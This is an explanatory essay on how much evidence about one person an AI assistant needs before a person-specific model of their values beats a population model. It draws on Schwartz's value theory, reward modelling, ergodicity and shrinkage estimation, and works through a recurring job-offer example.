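# How much individual evidence an AI needs before trusting a person-specific model of their values

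## What a person-specific model of values is and what it competes with

An AI system that writes, advises or decides on someone's behalf needs some estimate of what that person cares about. Developers can build a population model, which draws on data about many people's values and applies unchanged to each of them, or a person-specific model, whose content depends on evidence about one individual. The population model rests on far more data but will be wrong for anyone unusual. A person-specific model can be right about unusual people, but the evidence behind it is often a handful of remarks and choices. How much evidence justifies switching from a population model to a person-specific one is a question for statistics and psychology as well as AI research.

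Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mail and calendar. Over several months, it has recorded three times when she put her career before her family. She flew to a conference on her son's birthday, worked through a family holiday, and took a promotion with longer hours although her partner objected. Now a company abroad offers her a job, and she asks the assistant to draft a reply.

If the assistant follows the population model, it drafts a reply that would suit most people with such an offer. The reply gives thanks, asks some questions about salary and relocation, and requests two weeks to talk it over at home. If the assistant follows the person-specific model, it treats the three episodes as a pattern and drafts an eager acceptance. It can also ask her whether she wants to accept, negotiate or decline. Asking takes some of her attention, and an assistant that asked about everything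 would be of little use. But her answer would be about this offer, while the three episodes are about other things.

Some mistakes are harder to fix than others. She can edit an over-cautious draft, but an acceptance that she skims and sends may be hard to take back. Premature personalization means acting on a person-specific model before there is enough evidence to make it better than the population model. The opposite mistake is to keep treating her as the average person after years of evidence that she isn't.

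### Values, choices and tastes

AI researchers who measure values often borrow the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Norms and attitudes usually concern particular actions, objects or situations; values are more abstract. They also form an order of priority, and this order is what characterises a person. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Starting from self-direction, with universalism closing the loop, they are:

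| Value | Goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
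| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

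Neighbouring values share a motive, so one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict: openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Seeking personal success (achievement) often gets in the way of helping others who need it (benevolence), but it may well raise a person's status (power). Schwartz cites evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People differ substantially in their priorities, but the pattern of conflicts appears to be much the same everywhere. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (2017) reports that the circle also fits most individuals' own questionnaire profiles. Whether a pattern found across people also holds over time within each of them is a separate question, which depends on a condition called ergodicity. Many AI studies use the longer list of 19 values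 that Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues placed on the same circle in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

"Career" and "family" are not on either list. The user who took the promotion may have wanted achievement, or power in the sense of status and money, or security for the family she seems to neglect. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, call such acts "value-ambivalent". Values on one side of the circle may motivate them in some people, and values on the opposite side in others. Across a sample the two associations cancel, so a population model could show no link between the act and any value, even if the link is strong in each individual.

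Skimina and colleagues also separate value traits from value states. A value trait is how important a value is to a person in general, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A value state is how important a value is to a person in what they are doing at one moment. To measure states, the team used experience sampling, which repeats short questions through daily life. Seven times a day for a week, they asked 374 people what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them in doing it. A person's value states can differ from their value traits without any inconsistency. Someone who prizes benevolence does not act benevolently on every occasion, but is more sensitive to occasions that call for it. A person can also consider two opposing values important and act on them at different times.

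The three episodes in the assistant's memory are therefore evidence about three states, and a user with a strong benevolence trait could have produced the same record. They may be poor evidence even about states. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States*, a study of 13,873 acts, found the circular structure of values in people's value states only when they had freely chosen the act. If a manager ordered the user to work through the holiday, that episode is probably weak evidence of her priorities.

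A person's values also differ from their tastes in style. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a value (what someone deems important) from a preference (what someone selects over something else). The user may like short emails with no exclamation marks whether she is accepting a job or refusing it, so an assistant could get her tone exactly right in a letter accepting a job she does not want. People mix the two when they judge an AI system's work. In the study, participants' ratings of how much AI-written answers sounded "like me" blended the position an answer took with how it was worded.

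Evidence about style also arrives faster than evidence about values, since nearly every message reveals something about style. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. Most of the advice requests therefore gave no evidence of how the person settles such a conflict.

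### How an AI system comes to hold a model of values

Developers commonly start from preference pairs. A preference pair is a record that a person preferred one response to another; Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, illustrates the task with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and the question of which is better. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which scores an AI system's responses by how much it expects people to prefer them. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

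P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

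A reward model trained on pairs from many people, with no input for who made each choice, is a population model. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that this procedure treats differences between users as noise around one shared ranking. Suppose 73 of 100 users always prefer a cautious reply to a job offer and 27 always prefer a bold one. The fitted model scores the cautious reply about one point higher, and the formula would give the same result for 100 identical users who each choose caution 73% of the time.

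Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of winning against the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If, hypothetically, 80% of users each gain one unit of benefit from the omission and 20% each lose ten, the average user is worse off by 1.2 units, but the pooled model still favours leaving the grant out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled comparisons yield a score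 that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers, rather than a neutral "human preference".

So how to build the default that a person-specific model has to beat is itself open to debate, and building it can even require repeated data from the same people. Aiyer and Shao build on an earlier proof that one comparison per user can fail to identify the option with the highest average benefit, however many users take part. In the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

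A reward model can also include the individual. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give each user u a set of weights on a few shared scoring directions and split those weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share the term w̄, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. If every δ_u is zero, only the population model remains. We can therefore compare the two models by testing whether including the departures raises held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data not used to fit the model.

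The assistant in the job-offer case would more likely work from a written description of the user, which a developer places in the prompt or the system keeps as memory. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with 152 real questionnaire profiles. They correlated each person's ranking of the relevant values with the ranking that a second language model detected in the responses. The correlation was 0.131 with no information about the person and 0.133 with age, gender, ethnicity and politics, so demographic facts added almost nothing. It rose to 0.292 with the full value profile in the prompt, and to 0.522 when the system picked out the two values most relevant to the request and the researchers also fine-tuned the model for them. A model can therefore have a correct profile and use it poorly. When human readers rated responses from the prompt-only version of the two-value method, scores for the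 targeted values rose only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

Those profiles came from a 57-item questionnaire. Memory built from ordinary conversation is a weaker source. Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with a friendly bot for about a month, exchanging about 159 messages each, and then had a language model fill in the same questionnaire on their behalf. The model's answers matched people's own scores exactly in 30.1% of cases and came within one point in 63.6%, with a correlation of about 0.58. A random guess on a six-point scale lands within one point a third to half of the time. Guessing the average person's answer for everybody would usually do better, and that is the baseline a person-specific model has to beat.

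Some of the errors came from gaps in the evidence. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model put him at 2 because the topic had never come up. Another participant remarked that someone who hears only about her job will form an impression only from her job, though "my job is just a certain part of my life". An assistant that sees only a user's work mail has the same problem, because it will record the times she chose work but not the evenings when she stopped working and went home.

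### What "enough evidence" has to be enough for

Whether three episodes are enough depends on what the assistant is trying to find out. Four questions are worth separating, in rising order of difficulty:

1. How important is a value to this person on average?
2. Does this person differ from the default at all?
3. How does this person trade one value off against another?
4. How do this person's priorities shift with situation and time?

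A value trait is the average importance a person gives to a value. Researchers can ask about it more or less directly in a questionnaire, but behaviour reveals it only in aggregate, over many occasions of different kinds. Three episodes from one part of a person's life are a poor sample, but more episodes from a wider range of situations would show how important the value is to them on average.

Difference from the default is harder to establish because it needs a comparison. The user may rank achievement high and still be ordinary in doing so. Suppose seven in ten people would have made each of her three choices, independently of one another. An average person would then make all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). If only three in ten would have made each choice, that falls to under 3%, and the same three choices are quite strong evidence that she is unusual. The assistant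 therefore has to know how people generally behave in those situations before it can tell whether she differs from them.

Scarce data can also make people look more different than they are. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) used the votes of 115 active Chatbot Arena users to rank chatbots for each user, then compared these rankings with the global one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 57% of users had a correlation with the global ranking below 0.1, which the paper takes as strong evidence that preferences diverge. But for the same users, the average correlation was 0.04 under Bradley-Terry and 0.43 under Elo, another rating method. A ranking fitted to one person's votes is noisy, and noise pulls these correlations towards zero, so it is hard to tell from them how much users actually disagree. Statisticians guard against this problem with shrinkage, which estimates each person's preferences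 as a weighted average of their own data and the population mean.

A model needs more than a ranking of values to predict trade-offs. Two people can both put achievement above benevolence and still disagree about how much family life a given career step is worth. The user gave up a birthday, a holiday and some evenings. A move abroad might mean that her partner loses a job and her children leave their school, and a person who makes small sacrifices for work can refuse a large one without contradiction. The assistant would also have to learn many exchange rates, since ten values make 45 pairs and 19 make 171. It could use Schwartz's circle to estimate the rates for pairs it has never observed, to the extent that the circle describes her.

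A person's priorities can change, so an estimate of them can go out of date. Schwartz notes that having dependent children leads parents to limit risky pursuits, and that people whose jobs give them freedom come to care more about self-direction. Perhaps all three episodes come from a period when she was working her way up, which ended when a promotion gave her what she wanted. To find out, the assistant would need observations from several situations and periods, but each distinction it draws leaves fewer observations in each group. If it splits three episodes between two periods, at least one period will have only one episode or none.

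What the assistant needs to know depends on the action. A rough idea of average importance is enough to decide whether the draft should ask first about the role or the relocation package. Whether to accept the offer depends on how she weighs career against family now, for a sacrifice of this size. The three episodes don't settle that, but the assistant can ask her about this offer without a general model of her trade-offs.

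## When a pattern across people holds for one person

With evidence from only three episodes, an assistant would have to fill in most of its model of the user from patterns that researchers found by comparing people. Such a pattern can hold across a population without holding for anyone in it. Typing is the usual example. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, describe a sample of people who each type for a minute. The fast typists make fewer mistakes than the slow ones, yet any one of them who hurries will make more mistakes than usual. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, attribute the reversal to skill. Better typists are both faster and more accurate, so differences between people mostly reflect how well they type.

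Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. On a single occasion, the correlation between speed and errors across typists was −0.70, but the correlations within individual typists clustered around +0.3. An employer choosing between typists can rely on the −0.70, but a typist deciding whether to slow down needs the +0.3.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a result about a group also holds for its members. Kurz calls it something of a special case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association weakens, vanishes or reverses once a third variable is taken into account. In the typing data, the third variable is who is typing. Reversals also occur in real data. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, a study of more than 4,000 people, found that associations between brain activity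 and behaviour reversed between the group and individual levels.

People can make the same mistake with proportions. Hamaker and Hoekstra note that if 20% of adults smoke, it doesn't follow that each adult smokes 20% of the time. Similarly, a reward model fitted to pooled choices cannot distinguish users who disagree with one another from users who each waver in their own choices.

### Ergodicity and its two conditions

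Between-person structure is how values vary together across different people, and within-person structure is how they vary together across occasions in one person. In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), the psychologist Peter Molenaar used ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics, to work out when the two must agree.

The argument starts from a box of data with persons along one edge, variables along another and occasions along the third. A survey is a slice through the box at one occasion. One person's diary is a slice at right angles to it. A researcher can calculate means, variances and correlations from either slice. The process behind the data is ergodic if, given enough data, the results are the same whichever person or occasion the researcher picks. Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person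 structures*, write this for normally distributed data as

μ_t = μ_i and Σ_t = Σ_i, for every person i and every occasion t

Here μ_t and Σ_t are the means and covariances across people at occasion t, while μ_i and Σ_i are the means and covariances across occasions in person i.

A pattern across people holds for one person only if two conditions are both met. The first is homogeneity, which means that the same process generates everyone's data, so people are interchangeable. The second is stationarity, which means that this process does not change over time, so averages stay constant, without trends or cycles, and the way each day depends on the day before stays the same.

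In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, Molenaar (2015) restates the argument that standard statistical methods in psychology pool people's scores and so treat each person as a replica of the others. Under Birkhoff's ergodic theorem of 1931, pooled results carry over to individuals only if the process is stationary, meaning its statistical properties stay the same over time, and people are homogeneous, meaning the same statistical model fits everyone. Learning, development and adaptation violate the first condition because they involve growth or decline, and differences between people violate the second. If either condition fails, Molenaar concludes, there is "no lawful relation" between how people vary from one another and how one person varies over time, so anyone who wants to know about individuals has to study individuals over time. Few psychologists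 seem to have acted on this. In *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, Speelman, Parker and colleagues reviewed a year of articles in three major journals and concluded that most researchers assume group results apply to individuals.

Homogeneity requires people to have the same average levels as well as the same reactions. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a diary study in which a drink lowers everyone's anxiety by the same amount. A survey on a single evening still finds more anxiety among the people who drank more, because people have different average levels of drinking and anxiety. Those differences alone break ergodicity. Values are not homogeneous either, because people have different value traits.

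### How a survey mixes the two levels

We can calculate how far a survey can mislead. Suppose researchers ask people how important achievement and benevolence are to them at this moment. Each answer is the sum of the person's usual level and a fluctuation around it. For both values, usual levels have a variance of 1 across people, and fluctuations have a variance of 1 over time. The usual levels of the two values correlate at +0.6, perhaps because some people rate everything as important. The fluctuations correlate at −0.4, because time spent on one value often leaves less for the other.

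A survey on one occasion records only the sums. With variances of 1, each correlation is also a covariance, and the covariances add up: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The variances add up as well, to 2 for each value. The survey correlation is therefore

r = 0.2 / √(2 × 2) = 0.10

The two values are related both across people and within each person, although the survey makes them look almost unrelated. Surveying a million people would only give the 0.10 more precisely. Asking each person on ten independent occasions and averaging the answers would raise the correlation to 0.51, because averaging removes most of the fluctuation and leaves each person's usual levels. More occasions would bring it closer to +0.6. To find the −0.4, researchers have to keep the occasions separate and compare each answer with that person's own average.

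Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, treats the general case. Let b_x and b_y be the shares of each value's variance that come from lasting differences between people. Then

r = r_between × √(b_x × b_y) + r_within × √((1 − b_x) × (1 − b_y))

In the example both shares are one half, so both weights are 0.5. But the weights don't always add up to 1, so the survey correlation is a weighted sum of the two correlations, not a weighted average. If lasting differences account for 90% of the variance in one value and 10% in the other, each weight is only 0.3. A correlation of 0.5 at both levels would then give a survey correlation of 0.3.

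### What an average within-person correlation hides

So far everyone has had the same within-person correlation of −0.4, but people probably differ in this too. Someone who works long hours to support her parents may care most about achievement on the days when she cares most about benevolence. The table shows three populations in which a one-occasion survey gives a correlation of 0.10 and the within-person correlation, calculated from everyone's fluctuations together, is −0.4.

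| Population | Individual correlations | Variance of fluctuations | Mean of the individual correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 for everyone | 1 for everyone | −0.4 |
| B | −0.8 for two-thirds, +0.4 for one-third | 1 for everyone | −0.4 |
| C | −0.8 for half, +0.8 for half | 1.5 for the first half, 0.5 for the second | 0 |

In population B, nobody has the average correlation, and an assistant that relied on it would predict the wrong direction for one user in three. In population C, −0.4 isn't the average of the individual correlations, because people whose priorities fluctuate a lot contribute more to it than people whose priorities are steady: (1.5 × −0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 2 = −0.4. Hamaker points out this difference between the within-person correlation and the average person-specific one. Following people over time is therefore not enough on its own, because a researcher who then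 pools their fluctuations has averaged over people again.

Such differences do occur. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* reports that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals, the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. Research on moral judgment often doesn't show whether people differ in this way because, according to *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, it often reports that participants judged one act to be worse than another without saying how many of them did. In *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science*, Moeller (2022) relays a simple remedy from the psychologist Jens Asendorpf, which is to report the percentage of individuals whose own pattern matches the group result. That percentage would be 100 in population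 A and 67 in population B.

### Conditional equivalence

Voelkle and colleagues accept that the structure found across people almost never matches the structure within one person outright, but they argue that this doesn't make the two unrelated. They ask what makes the structures differ, and whether they match once a statistical model accounts for those causes. If they do, the structures are conditionally equivalent.

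To test this, the team simulated 100 people on 80 occasions, each time with three indicators of one underlying trait. They compared each person's structure with the structure across people at every occasion, for 8,000 tests in total. Each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, so about 99% should find no difference if the structures are identical. The team then added one complication at a time and repeated the tests, first ignoring the complication and then allowing for it.

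| Complication | No difference found, complication ignored | No difference found, complication modelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | n/a |
| Carry-over from one occasion to the next | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| Two groups with different variances | 62.7% | 98.9% |
| Steady upward trend | 9.8% | 99.1% |
| 30-day cycle | 85.3% | 98.3% |

All four have counterparts in a person's values. A deadline can keep achievement on someone's mind for days (carry-over). Parents may hold different values from people without children (groups), ambition may build up over the early years of a career (trend), and priorities may change every weekend (cycle).

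In the simulation, for example, 0.8 of each occasion's level carried over to the next. The total variance was 1, the same as across people, but only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of it was new on any occasion. A model has to account for this carry-over to compare the two structures correctly. It can then convert between new and total variance and find that the structures match.

Real people matched less well in the COGITO study, in which 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties rated how attentive, interested and alert they felt in 100 daily sessions. At first, only two of the 10,100 comparisons showed no difference. The share with no difference rose to 31% after the team subtracted each person's own average, to 42% after they allowed for carry-over, and to about 54% after they analysed men and women separately.

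Voelkle and colleagues call this a glass that is half full or half empty, but the evidence for a match may be weaker than that suggests. A test can miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't establish that the structures are the same. The largest gain came from removing people's averages, which, for values, are much of what an assistant needs to know. Individuals also varied widely, from one woman whose structure never matched the between-person structure to another whose structure matched it on nearly every occasion. An assistant would not know which of the two a new user resembled, and the team needed 100 days of ratings from each woman to learn how often her structure matched.

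### Weaker conditions than ergodicity

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus found that ergodicity failed in several datasets, and wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried objected in a short letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. If a process is ergodic, all group findings generalise to individuals, but a particular finding can generalise even when the process is not ergodic.

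A change to the survey example shows that they are right. If the between-person correlation is −0.4 instead of +0.6, and the correlation within every person is still −0.4, the survey gives (−0.4 − 0.4)/2 = −0.4, the same as the correlation within each person. People still have different usual levels, so the process is not ergodic, but the correlation generalises. To generalise, the quantity of interest, here a correlation, only has to be the same at both levels and in each person.

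The pattern across people and the pattern within one person need to match only under certain conditions if the conclusion is limited to those conditions, for example if it applies only to parents, or only after the analyst has removed a trend. *Ergodic subspace analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) presents a method for separating the dimensions on which the two patterns agree from those that mainly reflect differences between people or changes within them. An assistant could then use population data for the dimensions on which they agree, but not for the others.

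Adolf and Fried also point to randomised experiments. Random assignment balances out differences between people, so the result can be read as an effect within "the (average) person", provided the effect is stable over time. But that average may not describe any individual. Suppose a reminder about family makes 70% of people one point keener to stay at home and 30% one point less keen. The experiment would correctly measure an average effect of +0.4 points, even though nobody changed by that amount.

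Molenaar's "no lawful relation" is therefore too strong if taken literally, because Hamaker's formula is a lawful relation between the levels. But nobody can use the formula to work out the values at each level from a single survey. A result of 0.10 fits +0.6 between people and −0.4 within them, −0.4 between and +0.6 within, or 0.10 at both levels. Molenaar and his critics agree that only repeated observations can separate these cases.

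If studies of other people showed that a within-person correlation hardly varies from person to person, as in population A, an assistant could apply it to a new user from the first day. If the correlation varied as much as in population B, the assistant would need repeated observations of that user.

Comparisons between people can also teach us about individuals indirectly. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that evidence that smoking causes cancer comes largely from comparing smokers with non-smokers, although the disease develops within each person. Such comparisons rule out theories that fail to predict their results. This kind of inference is weaker, and it needs a theory of how the process works in a person, because a correlation across people may not hold within one person.

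### Which population claims about values survive

A claim about a population average does not require ergodicity. If a representative survey finds that people on average rate benevolence above power, that is true of the population however much its members differ. The average is also a reasonable starting guess about a user the assistant knows nothing about, because guessing the average for everyone gives a smaller mean squared error than guessing any other single value. For this use, the average has to come from recent enough data on a population like the user's.

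A base rate also applies to one person at a first encounter. If 73% of replies to job offers are cautious, the assistant should put the chance that a new user wants a cautious one at 73%, whether 73% of people are always cautious or everyone is cautious 73% of the time. The distinction matters from the second offer onward. Suppose the user was cautious the first time. If people never vary, she will certainly be cautious again, but if everyone varies alike, the chance is still 73%. Her first choice is therefore strong evidence of what she will choose next in the first population and no evidence in the second, and data with one choice per person cannot show which population she belongs to.

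Correlations across people can improve a first guess about how someone's values compare with other people's. In the original survey example, if the user's usual rating of achievement is one point above the average person's, the best guess is that her usual rating of benevolence is 0.6 points above average. If the assistant has only a single answer from her about achievement, one point above average, the best guess is that her answer about benevolence at the same moment would be 0.1 points above average. The survey's 0.10 is the right number for this second guess. But if achievement matters one point more to her today than it usually does, neither figure applies. Benevolence probably matters less to her than usual. The drop would be 0.4 points if she is like everyone in population A, but otherwise it could be larger, smaller or absent.

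One person's trade-offs do not follow from the population's. Suppose half of all employees would move abroad for a 10% raise and the other half would need 90%. The minimum raise they would accept is 50% on average. An assistant that applied that average to each user would wrongly turn down a move with a 30% raise for someone in the first group and wrongly accept one with a 60% raise for someone in the second.

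A pattern across people also doesn't show how the user would react to a change. Borsboom and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, note that even if taller people walk faster, surgery to make someone taller would not speed them up. Likewise, people in well-paid jobs abroad may care less about living near their relatives than people who stayed at home. That could be because those who cared less were readier to leave, in which case the pattern doesn't show how the user would feel after a year away. Nor does it show whether she would change her mind if the company raised its offer or her partner found work there. To learn that, the assistant would have to see how she responds when her circumstances change, or ask her.

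## How many observations statistical theory asks for

Suppose the assistant wants to estimate one of the user's value traits, such as how important achievement is to her on average. Each thing she does or says provides one noisy reading. The assistant can use the population mean, the average of her own readings, or a mix of the two. The best choice depends on how much people differ from one another and how much one person's readings vary around her own average.

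### Mixing a person's data with the average

Let t² be the variance of people's true levels around the population mean, and s² the variance of a single reading around the person's true level. If the assistant guesses the population mean for everyone, its mean squared error is t², however long it has known the user. If it averages n independent readings of her, its error is s²/n. Shrinkage combines the two:

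estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × population mean

For any weight w, the error is w²·s²/n + (1 − w)²·t². The first term is noise from her readings, and the second is the cost of pulling her towards the average person. The error is smallest when

w = n·t² / (n·t² + s²)

and it then equals (1 − w)·t², which is lower than both t² and s²/n.

Take t² = 0.3 and s² = 0.7, so that two readings of the same person correlate at 0.3.

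| Readings | Error of population mean | Error of own average | Error of shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 21 | 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

Her own average beats the population mean from the third reading on, but shrinkage beats both from the first. As long as the assistant only has to estimate something, it never needs to switch from one to the other. It can start at the population mean and move towards her own data as the readings come in.

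Psychologists call the weight w reliability, the share of the variance in people's averages that comes from lasting differences between people. Three readings give a reliability of 0.56, and reaching 0.9, a demanding standard, takes 21 readings.

Premature personalization here means giving her data too much weight. According to the error formula, a mixture has less error than the population mean as long as the weight on her data is less than twice the correct one. After one reading the correct weight is 0.3, so any weight below 0.6 improves on the default. A weight of 1 more than doubles the error, from 0.30 to 0.70.

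Shrinkage gives the best estimates on average across people, but not for every person. If true levels follow a normal distribution, then after three readings about one person in ten, those furthest from the mean, would be better estimated by their own average. Shrinkage is still much more accurate for them than the population mean, but its estimates adjust slowly to how unusual they are.

To set the weight, developers need to know t² and s², which they can learn only from repeated data on many people. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated the equivalent of t² by taking the variance of people's individual fits and subtracting the variance due to sampling noise. The data came from 1,394 people who each gave at least six ratings of chatbot answers on a 0–100 scale. On held-out ratings, the typical error was 25.52 points with one fit for everybody, 23.73 with a separate fit for each person and 23.33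 with shrinkage. Shrinkage was more accurate than the separate fit for 77% of people.

Raj's correction adjusted for how people use a rating scale, not for what they value. It stretched or shifted a person's predicted ratings without changing their order, so accuracy in predicting which answer people would prefer stayed at 68%. Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences between raters.

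All these counts assume independent readings. If half of each fluctuation carries over to the next reading, the variance of the average in a long record is multiplied by (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3. Her own average then doesn't beat the population mean until the sixth reading, and a reliability of 0.9 requires 62 readings instead of 21. Three successive readings give about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Estimating the carry-over itself, or any other pattern of change over time, requires even longer records.

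### A hundred messages from one context

Carry-over fades if the assistant waits long enough between readings. Context is a more stubborn problem. People differ in how they behave at work, at home and among friends, and not all in the same way. One user may be more ambitious at work than her general level would suggest, while another is less so. Suppose the variance of 0.7 within a person consists of 0.3 for such lasting differences between her contexts and 0.4 for passing fluctuations. With m messages from each of k contexts, the error of her own average as an estimate of her general level is

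0.3/k + 0.4/(k × m)

A hundred messages from her work mail give an error of 0.3 + 0.004 = 0.304, no better than the 0.30 from using the population mean. Ten messages, one from each of ten contexts, give an error of 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

Shrinkage with the correct weight, here about one half, lowers the error for the hundred work messages to 0.151. A million work messages would lower it only to 0.150, because the extra messages would just give a more precise estimate of what she is like at work. Three messages from three contexts, also shrunk with the correct weight, give a lower error of 0.131.

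An assistant that overlooks this will also be far too confident. If it treats the hundred work messages as independent readings of her general level, it gives them a weight of 0.98 and calculates an error of 0.007. The true error is 0.29, about forty times as large.

If the assistant just drafts her work mail, it only needs to know what she is like at work, and it can estimate that from a hundred messages with an error of 0.004. The estimate is less reliable when the assistant applies it to something outside work, such as a move abroad with her family.

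### Counting choices

Many of the assistant's observations are choices between two options rather than readings on a scale, and a single choice carries little information. Suppose the user picks the career option with probability p whenever career and family conflict. A statistician wants to tell this from a coin flip, with a 5% risk of a false alarm (in a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. The number of choices needed is approximately

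n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

This gives 194 choices for a 60% preference and 47 for a 70% preference. Halving a preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of choices needed. Three choices can never pass such a test, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time, but six matching choices out of six would pass.

The assistant doesn't always need that much certainty. If it only has to guess which option she tends to choose, it can follow the majority of her past choices. If she chooses one option 60% of the time, the majority of three choices is right 65% of the time and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If she chooses it 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time.

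Sometimes the right comparison is with the average user rather than a coin flip. Even then, evidence that a person differs from the average is worth collecting only if the difference could change what the assistant does. In the earlier example, 73% of replies to job offers were cautious. If this user would choose a cautious reply 60% of the time, the assistant would need about 98 of her choices to tell her apart from the average, and the cautious reply would still be the better guess.

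### Ten values instead of one

So far the assistant has had only one trait or one trade-off to learn. If each reading bears on only one of Schwartz's ten values, reaching a reliability of 0.9 for all ten takes 210 readings. Measuring the trade-off within each of the 45 pairs of values separately, at 47 choices per pair, would take 2,115 choices. Fewer are needed if a single set of ten weights determines all her trade-offs, because nine ratios then give all 45 exchange rates. Even so, the data needed grow at least in proportion to the number of values.

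Other users can supply some of the data needed. *One for All* (2022) studies a model in which each person has an ideal point in a space of d features and everyone judges distance in the same way. Learning this shared notion of distance takes D measurements in total, and locating each person's ideal point takes another d, so with K users, each must supply at least d + D/K measurements on average. With ten features, D is 55, so a lone user would have to supply 65 measurements, but each of a thousand users would have to supply only slightly more than ten. Adding more users can't bring this below ten, because other people's measurements can't locate her ideal point.

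Recruiting more people also cannot make up for too few answers per person. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) proves that if users give d or fewer answers each, and the items have no special structure, even infinitely many users reveal nothing about the notion of distance they share, because each new user adds at least as many unknowns as answers. Both results assume users report exactly how much they prefer one option to the other, so a developer working from real choices would need more of them.

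The savings are larger if people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared patterns. *Preference Completion* (2015) shows that with r patterns, about r × (1 + items/users) comparisons per user are necessary and, up to a logarithmic factor, sufficient. For 10,000 users, 1,000 items and ten patterns, the minimum is about 11 comparisons each. The paper proves that about 90 times as many are enough, ignoring constants, but modelling each user alone would take about 70 times more than that. A user whose tastes don't fit the shared patterns gains less, and a few answers may not reveal the mismatch.

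The assistant can also reduce the number of observations it needs by asking good questions. In an earlier example, half of all employees would move abroad for a 10% raise and the other half would need 90%. An assistant that knew this could find out which half a new user belongs to by asking whether she would move for a 50% raise. Her past choices might never show this, because she made them for other reasons.

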